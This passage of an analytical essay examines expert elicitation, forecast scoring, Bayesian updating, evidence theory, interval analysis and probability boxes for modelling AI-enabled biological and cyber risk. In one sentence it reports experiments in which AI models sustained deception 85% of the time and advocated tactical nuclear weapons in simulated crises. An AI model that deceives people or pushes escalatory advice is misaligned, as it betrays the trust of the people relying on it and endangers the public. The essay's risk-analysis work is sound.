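The classical model tests experts, but it assumes that there are experts to test. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, defends elicitation by arguing that every part of science needs judgement. An elicited distribution is subjective, but so are many other choices in a statistical analysis, and the remedy is to make each judgement "as carefully, as objectively, and as scientifically as possible". The engineers' rules for Type B uncertainties are based on the same idea.

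This is a good answer to anyone who rejects elicited numbers merely because they are opinions, but it is less helpful for choosing between elicitation procedures. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available methods, ran experiments on some of them, and found that the recommendations on almost every choice lacked empirical evidence. An analyst can therefore follow a respected protocol exactly without knowing how much its steps improve the estimates.

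Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also considers elicitation valuable, but he distinguishes topics on which somebody knows enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. The difficulty is that elicitation produces similar-looking curves for both. Nine people will give percentiles for the number of future attackers as readily as for the strength of a containment building.

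In his slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. He would use it only when even the best available research will not give decision makers enough information in the time they have. By this standard, analysts should not ask experts how much AI helps a novice if they could measure it with a few months of laboratory work. The number of people who want to attack is a better candidate for elicitation because no experiment can measure it, provided that somebody knows enough to make an informed estimate.

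O'Hagan and Morgan are largely compatible. O'Hagan mainly explains how to elicit judgments, while Morgan also considers whether to elicit them at all. For AI, the natural way to find out whether anyone's judgments are worth eliciting is to look at forecasts people have already made.

### Forecasts of AI capability

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

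AI systems were already close to that capability, which the survey treated as one possible future. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This alone does not show that AI had met the survey's condition, because a top team is harder to beat than most individuals.

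An expert who gives a conditional estimate of 1.5% should believe 1.5% once AI meets the condition. Later evidence suggests that people do not revise so readily. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes another survey by the Institute, which began after August 2025. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The panel and the wording were different, so this is only a hint. Still, a conditional estimate may partly reflect how alarming the condition sounds while it is still hypothetical.

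Halstead and Righetti asked respondents when AI would give a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers the ability to develop elite exploits. The median expert answered 2031, and the median superforecaster 2029. During the survey, from July 2025 to January 2026, the leading AI systems were good at finding software flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos then dramatically improved on that weakness, and Halstead and Righetti now say both dates appear conservative.

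They find it hard to rule out that a version of Mythos without strong safeguards would reach the level they had described, but they don't call the forecasts wrong. When they wrote, nobody had publicly released such a version, and they had not studied Mythos's exploits in depth. They defined the level by the share of hackers who succeed within three months, so settling the question would take a trial with real hackers.

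Both surveys suggest that people expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, and Parry and colleagues remark that benchmark results have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. But raising every elicited estimate of uplift to correct for this would have made the estimates for biology worse.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks without a teacher. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

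The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with effects ranging from a large hindrance to substantial help.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success and a 73% chance if it tripled them, much lower than they had intended. A company that cited this trial as proof that its system gives no uplift would therefore be overstating the evidence.

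Other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the internet group completed each step, with one exception.

To use this information, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together after seeing the data. The model gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

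Risk analysts could easily misuse the 1.42 ratio, which describes a single task. If they split an attack into three steps and applied the ratio to each, they would get a combined ratio of 1.42³, or about 2.9. But the same Bayesian model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

People gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4.

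Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to notice when an AI system is wrong, and the systems were often wrong about the materials for one of the core tasks. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI system. METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them troubleshoot. But the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so lack of practice may not fully explain the results.

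### Scoring the forecasts of the trial

The trial is one of the few chances to score estimates of uplift rather than estimates of AI test results. The table compares the median forecasts with the outcome for the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
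| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They caution that the groups are small and that this is a single noisy result. The virologists probably did worst because their expertise makes it hard for them to imagine how much a beginner struggles in a laboratory. The result is still some evidence against the health-care guidance mentioned above, which recommends subject experts over people trained in probability.

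However, the ranking depends on which input the analyst needs. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.3, close to the Bayesian model's 1.32. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. An analyst who had a measured baseline and needed only the multiplier would have done better with the virologists, perhaps by luck. Using the virologists' baseline as well would have made estimated harm 4.5 times too high.

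### Updating an elicited input

Suppose an analyst had used the forecasters' medians in a risk model before the trial and now wants to revise them. As in the phishing example, the analyst can treat a forecast as imaginary data, with *a* successes and *b* failures as the two numbers of a beta distribution. If *s* of *n* real people then succeed, Bayes' rule adds the real results to the imaginary ones:

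$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\;\rightarrow\;\text{Beta}(a+s,\;b+n-s), \qquad \text{new mean}=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

If the prior mean for the AI group is the median forecast of 27% and the prior counts as 10 novices, *a* is 2.7 and *b* is 7.3. The trial adds 4 successes and 73 failures, so the new mean is 6.7/87, or 7.7%. With the same prior weight, the internet group's mean falls from 12% to 7.2%.

The next table shows how much the weight matters. The flat prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

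| Prior | Rate with AI | Rate with internet only | Ratio | Chance that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.3% | 7.7% | 0.8 | 37% |
| Forecasts, worth 10 novices | 7.7% | 7.2% | 1.1 | 55% |
| Forecasts, worth 100 novices | 17.5% | 9.7% | 1.8 | 99% |

The last two rows use the same forecasts and the same trial. An analyst who gave the forecasts as much weight as results from 100 novices would still be almost certain that AI helps, even though the AI group did slightly worse in the trial.

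The analyst can also identify the unreasonable prior by calculating how likely each one, before the trial data are included, makes a result as low as the one observed. Four or fewer successes among 77 had a probability of about 1 in 26 under the prior worth 10 novices and about 1 in 14,000 under the prior worth 100. The analyst should discard the second prior rather than average it with the data, because it made the observed result so improbable.

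Updating the two rates separately also wastes information. Whoever overestimated how well novices would do without AI probably overestimated how well they would do with it, for the same reasons. An analyst could allow for this by eliciting the baseline rate and the ratio between the two rates, instead of each rate separately. A low result in the internet group would then also lower the estimate for the AI group, while the ratio would change only when the groups differed.

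### The trial's own priors and its age

Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model used weakly informative priors, which gently keep each quantity within a reasonable range, instead of priors based on the forecasts. This was a sensible choice for a trial report because readers can compare the forecasts with a result that the forecasts did not influence. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so even a mild prior can influence the estimate, as the first two rows of the table suggest. The analysis code is public, so a sceptic can change the priors and rerun it.

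A less visible assumption, that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, has more influence. Because of it, a clear benefit in growing cells raises the estimate for tasks that hardly anyone completed. This helps to explain why the ratio for the core tasks rises from 0.79 in the raw data to 1.32 in the model. Hong and colleagues chose this model from four candidates by testing how well each predicted left-out data, and the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But deciding how much a benefit on one laboratory task should raise the estimate for another requires a judgement about biology, which can't be seen in the prior on any single rate.

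The trial also tested systems that are now old. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and METR counts four new frontier models that companies launched during the trial. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

The AI group's result goes out of date faster than the internet group's, because what a novice can do with AI may change with each new system. Novices' success with the internet alone changes slowly, so the 6.6% should remain useful for years. METR values the trial partly because it settled some of a long disagreement about this baseline. A crude way to allow for the faster aging of the AI result is to count each person in that group as a quarter of a person. With the prior worth 10 novices, the estimated success rate with AI becomes 3.7/29.25, or 12.6%, and the ratio to the internet group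 rises from 1.1 to 1.8. The quarter is itself an assumption, and as the trial gets older, more of the estimate comes from the prior.

New data would be better, and METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. This trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. There seems to be no published repeat with 2026 systems.

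After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. That is close agreement on a question most of them had just got wrong, and they may be relying too heavily on one result. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would typically move the result of a 77-person group by about 3 percentage points.

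### From capability to intent and damage

In these forecasts, people underestimated how soon AI systems would do well on tests and overestimated how much the systems would help novices with laboratory work. No single correction to expert forecasts about AI would have fixed both errors. Accuracy on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the other, even though both concern capability. It is even weaker evidence of accuracy in judgements about intent and damage.

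Parry and colleagues' survey provides a small direct test. The 15 people who forecast the laboratory trial most accurately gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But these accurate forecasters still disagreed widely about that risk. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

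The trial's result also had little effect on estimates of harm. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeed, the forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7%. They evidently think that a fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the danger, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are not novices.

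Estimates of damage are easier to test because official figures are published regularly. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. If losses kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, so even the rapid-progress forecast implies that growth will slow.

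The 2026 figure could soon serve as a seed question, and an analyst could give more weight to the experts who came closest. That would be a useful test of judgement about ordinary fraud but would reveal less about rare disasters. The same panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but that forecast may not be resolved in time for a risk model that has to support decisions this year.

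Seed questions about intent are hard to write. An analyst can ask how many groups carried out a certain kind of attack last year, but the answer depends on ability as well as intent. Respondents to the worm survey disagreed widely about whether states would be willing to attack, and researchers can't run a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to want to launch a worm. The most direct evidence is the history of attacks, but two billion-dollar worms in 16 years are too few to distinguish skill at judging attackers' motives from luck.

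## Ranges and bounds in place of a single distribution

Experts will give a distribution for a state's willingness to launch a computer worm, even though they have almost no history to base it on. Some risk analysts think nobody should assume or elicit a single distribution for such an input. They would give a lower and an upper value and make no claim about which values in between are more likely.

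### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues for this approach to estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in slang. His opening example is a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know how likely the die is to land on a star.

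The player knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this the Belief in a star. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The two figures differ because the player hasn't seen every side, and they would be equal if the player had.

These terms belong to evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory. The analyst divides a total of 1 into evidence that the event will happen (*C*), evidence that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

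$$\text{Belief}=C,\qquad \text{Plausibility}=C+I,\qquad p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

The probability *p* is 1/3 because a third of the sides the player has seen have stars. This assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. A player who thought each unseen side equally likely to be a star or a blank would put the probability at 42%. Belief and Plausibility do not depend on which assumption the player makes.

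Lohn applies the method to a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The 25% could come from someone with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance, who has strong evidence that extinction will not happen. It could also come from someone with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996, who has hardly any evidence either way. The second person's 25% is very fragile. If *N* fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would double to 50%, while Plausibility would rise only from 99.7% to 99.9%.

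The two groups could even have the same Belief. If *C* is 0.0005 for both groups, and *N* is 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the worried group, their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. The groups would agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts this happened, because the groups gave different reasons, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

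Lohn also cites experiments in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time and advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These percentages describe variability between runs. Experts do not know when a model would start to deceive people outside the experiment, or how far leaders would follow its advice in a real crisis. He thinks cyber intrusions are common enough to analyze with ordinary statistics, so his argument applies better to an attacker's intent or to rare disasters than to the success rate of phishing.

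### Combining experts in evidence theory

Suppose one expert puts 15% on a catastrophe, another puts 20%, and their evidence is independent. Lohn shows that the combined figures depend on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
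| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainder is evidence against a catastrophe, the weight on both experts agreeing is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead.

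Bayes' rule also gives 4.2% if both experts began at 50% and each then found evidence against a catastrophe. But most people would start far below 50%. If both experts began at 1%, and independent evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' rule gives 81%. An analyst who applies Dempster's rule to stated probabilities without asking where the experts started could be wrong by a factor of almost 20.

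Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He recommends only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. An analyst can use the answers without adopting either rule.

### Interval analysis

Most inputs to a risk model are quantities, and the simplest alternative to a distribution for a quantity is a range. *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) argues that analysts should use probability theory for variability and interval analysis for ignorance. Interval analysis carries only each input's lower and upper limits through the calculation.

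Suppose that criminals get into a firm's network in 10% to 40% of attempts, and that once inside they collect a ransom in 1% to 10% of cases. The analyst knows nothing else about either rate. The chance that an attempt ends in a ransom is then

$$[0.1,\;0.4]\times[0.01,\;0.1]=[0.001,\;0.04]$$

If an analyst instead gives both rates independent uniform distributions and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, the product has the same limits but little probability near them. Only 1.4% of draws fall below 0.002 and 1.2% above 0.035, and the middle 90% run from about 0.003 to 0.03. The product is near 0.04 only when both rates are near their upper limits, which rarely happens when the simulation draws them independently.

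This narrower answer relies on knowledge the analyst does not have. It assumes that all values within each rate's limits are equally likely, which is the maximum entropy choice but which nobody has observed. It also assumes that the two rates are independent. If firms with weak defences are also more likely to pay, or if the analyst has misjudged defences in general, both rates will be high together. If the two uniform inputs rise and fall exactly in step, 7.8% of draws exceed 0.035, compared with 1.2% when they are independent.

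Risk analysts disagree about how to solve such problems. Ferson posted a similar problem to a mailing list, and about two-thirds of the 55 people who replied used interval analysis, while almost a third used probability, mostly with uniform distributions (*What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, 1996).

The false precision grows with the number of inputs. In *Uncertainty*, a set of slides for the US government's biosecurity advisory board, Ferson (2014) shows that a result becomes more precise as an analyst adds inputs with uniform distributions, and asks what justifies this. If an analyst sums four such inputs with equal ranges, the middle 90% of the simulated totals cover 48% of the possible range. With 40 inputs, they cover 15%. As with the resistors in series, the narrowing is justified only if the errors are independent.

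### Probability boxes

Analysts usually know more about a quantity than its limits, but interval analysis doesn't use that knowledge. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya describe a way to use partial knowledge without making up the rest in *Whereof one cannot speak*. For a single distribution, the probability that a quantity is at most *x* rises from 0 to 1 along one curve as *x* increases. A probability box, or p-box, consists of two such curves and allows any distribution whose curve fits between them. *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (2013) points out that the box doesn't favour any of these distributions. The two curves move closer together with more data, and *Probability bound analysis* (2020) notes that they eventually merge.

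The expert who believes that a group makes 2 to 50 attempts a year might also give a median of 10 and rule out more than 200. The mean is lowest, at 7.9, if each part of the probability is at the bottom of its band, with 5% at 0, 45% at 2, 45% at 10 and 5% at 50. It is highest, at 37, if each part is at the top, with 5% at 2, 45% at 10, 45% at 50 and 5% at 200. The lognormal distribution's mean of 16 is one of many possible values between these bounds. If the expert ruled out only values above 1,000, the highest possible mean would be 77, so the upper bound depends heavily on a limit that the expert may have barely considered.

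Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) defend elicitation but recognise that an expert's few statements do not determine a single distribution. They also acknowledge that the usual practice of fitting a convenient curve does not account for the other curves that would fit the same statements.

P-boxes can also allow for unknown links between inputs. Ferson multiplies two quantities with known lognormal distributions, whose medians are 2 and 5, and calculates the probability that the product exceeds 14. If the quantities are independent, the probability is 6.5%. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anything from 0 to 25%. Trying different correlations does not cover this whole range, because correlation describes only one kind of relationship, and even a perfect correlation between the logarithms gives only 13%. This matters for AI because, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*,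 most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, with little justification.

A p-box is a poor way to represent two experts whose ranges don't overlap. A p-box wide enough for the earlier pair, with intervals of 1 to 10 and 100 to 1,000, also allows a distribution from 10 to 100, which neither expert believed, because a p-box cannot exclude values in the middle. Evidence theory can exclude them by assigning weight to each expert's interval separately. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews methods of building and combining both.

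### The Bayesian reply

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) hold that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They were responding to a 2002 workshop that compared methods on a set of challenge problems, which they argue do not resemble what experts can realistically tell an analyst. An expert who puts the ransom rate between 1% and 10% can usually say whether 9% would be more surprising than 3%, but interval analysis discards that judgement. Ferson agrees that using intervals alone can mean "saying less than you know", though he thinks a single distribution often means saying more than you know.

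Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. If we treat the four 90% credible intervals in the criminal-groups example as hard limits, the yearly harm could be anything from $5,000 to $3.2 billion. A regulator still has to allow or block the release, and will be relying on some figure in that range even if nobody writes down how likely each value is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says a regulator can take the upper bound out of caution or the lower bound to avoid unnecessary rules. That is a legitimate policy choice, but the analyst probably knows more than the regulator about which values are realistic, and reporting only the bounds leaves that knowledge out.

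Analysts can also score a stated probability once they know the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of an attack that later happened scores 0.64. A forecaster who said "0 to 60%" for the same attack could score anything from 0.16 to 1, and one who always says "0 to 100%" will never be wrong. If the virologists and the superforecasters had both given such ranges for the laboratory trial, analysts could not have compared them.

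The limits are also judgements, which is a bigger problem than their width. Ferson and colleagues' guarantee that their bounds contain the true answer holds only if the model is correct and every input's true value lies within its bounds. If each of twelve independent ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all twelve do is 28%. Asking experts for hard limits also relies on their judgement of extremes, which is poor.

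### Checking a decision across the whole set

Ferson responds to the complaint that the bounds are too wide by saying that analysts should add whatever information is missing. If they have none to add, he asks whether they want to mislead people. He also points out that wide bounds can still settle a decision.

Suppose criminals make 200 ransom attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. If the success rate is between 0.001 and 0.04, expected harm is between $200,000 and $8 million a year, whatever distributions the two rates have and however they are linked. A regulator can compare this range with a threshold.

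| Threshold for expected yearly harm | Distributions that exceed it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | All | Block |
| $3 million | Some | Unsettled |
| $20 million | None | Allow |

At a threshold of $100,000 or $20 million, the regulator's decision doesn't depend on the assumed distributions, so nobody has to defend a particular one, but at $3 million it does. If the two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, expected harm is $2.75 million, and the regulator would allow the release. If they have the same distributions but rise and fall together, expected harm is $3.2 million, and the regulator would block it.

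Researchers can then use the bounds to decide which rate to study. If they found that criminals get into the network in exactly 25% of attempts, expected harm could still be anywhere from $500,000 to $5 million. But if they found that the ransom rate is at most 3.75%, expected harm could not exceed $3 million, and the regulator could allow the release without learning more about the break-in rate.

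A regulator who blocks a release whenever any distribution exceeds the threshold is in effect using conservative values for every input, with the same risk of blocking almost everything. The rule also has to specify which test applies, because "Expected harm must be below $3 million" is ambiguous if the analyst reports a range. In the Sandia National Laboratories report *The Method of Belief Scales as a Means for Dealing with Uncertainty*, Pilch (2005) warns that regulatory language must fit the method, and that subjective distributions can give results that are neither consistent with what analysts know nor conservative.

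### When each treatment fits

A single distribution suits an input that somebody has measured, such as novices' success in the laboratory without AI, or one similar to quantities that experts have estimated well. It also does no harm for an input that hardly affects the result. The analyst can check this by setting the input to its lower and then its upper limit and seeing whether the decision changes.

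When an input affects the decision and experts can give percentiles but have no record of accuracy, a p-box represents their knowledge more faithfully than one fitted curve. When the experts can defend only the limits, the analyst should use an interval. One model can combine single distributions, p-boxes and intervals. If the result always rises with an interval input, the analyst can run the Monte Carlo simulation once at each end of the interval.

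The willingness of top-tier states to launch a worm is a good candidate for an interval. The historical record is consistent with a yearly chance of 0.2% to 17%. With the earlier mean damage of $39 billion, the expected loss is between $78 million and $6.6 billion a year. A precaution that cuts this loss by a fifth and costs $10 million a year is worth buying at every value in the range. If it costs $200 million a year, it is worth buying only if the yearly chance is above 2.6%, so even Halstead and Righetti's narrow interval of 1% to 5% doesn't settle the decision. Somebody then has to judge the states' motives, and that judgement should be open to challenge.

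None of these methods covers an attack that is missing from the model. Bounds help only with events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes from events that nobody has yet imagined.

### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Risk scientists also state how much knowledge supports a probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends grading this knowledge as strong, moderate or weak, and cites criteria by the risk researchers Flage and Aven. The assessor considers, for example, whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether reliable data exist and whether experts agree. A 5% chance based on thousands of recorded attacks and a 5% chance based on three colleagues' guesses are identical in a risk model, but a decision maker who sees the grades might act on the first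 and ask for more research on the second.

Wilson and colleagues report some consensus that a probability with a grade for the strength of the knowledge behind it is more informative and trustworthy than one with other kinds of uncertainty statement. The practice would be new to much of AI evaluation. In the studies of AI hiring tools that they reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability. They also stress that the grade does not measure the quality of the assessment. A careful team with little data should report weak knowledge, but may still do better work than a team with good data and hidden assumptions.

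Grading an input does not change the calculation, however. Halstead and Righetti, for example, stated low confidence in their willingness estimates, but this had no effect on their simulation. An analyst who grades an influential input as weak should also widen its distribution or replace it with bounds, so that the weakness affects the result.
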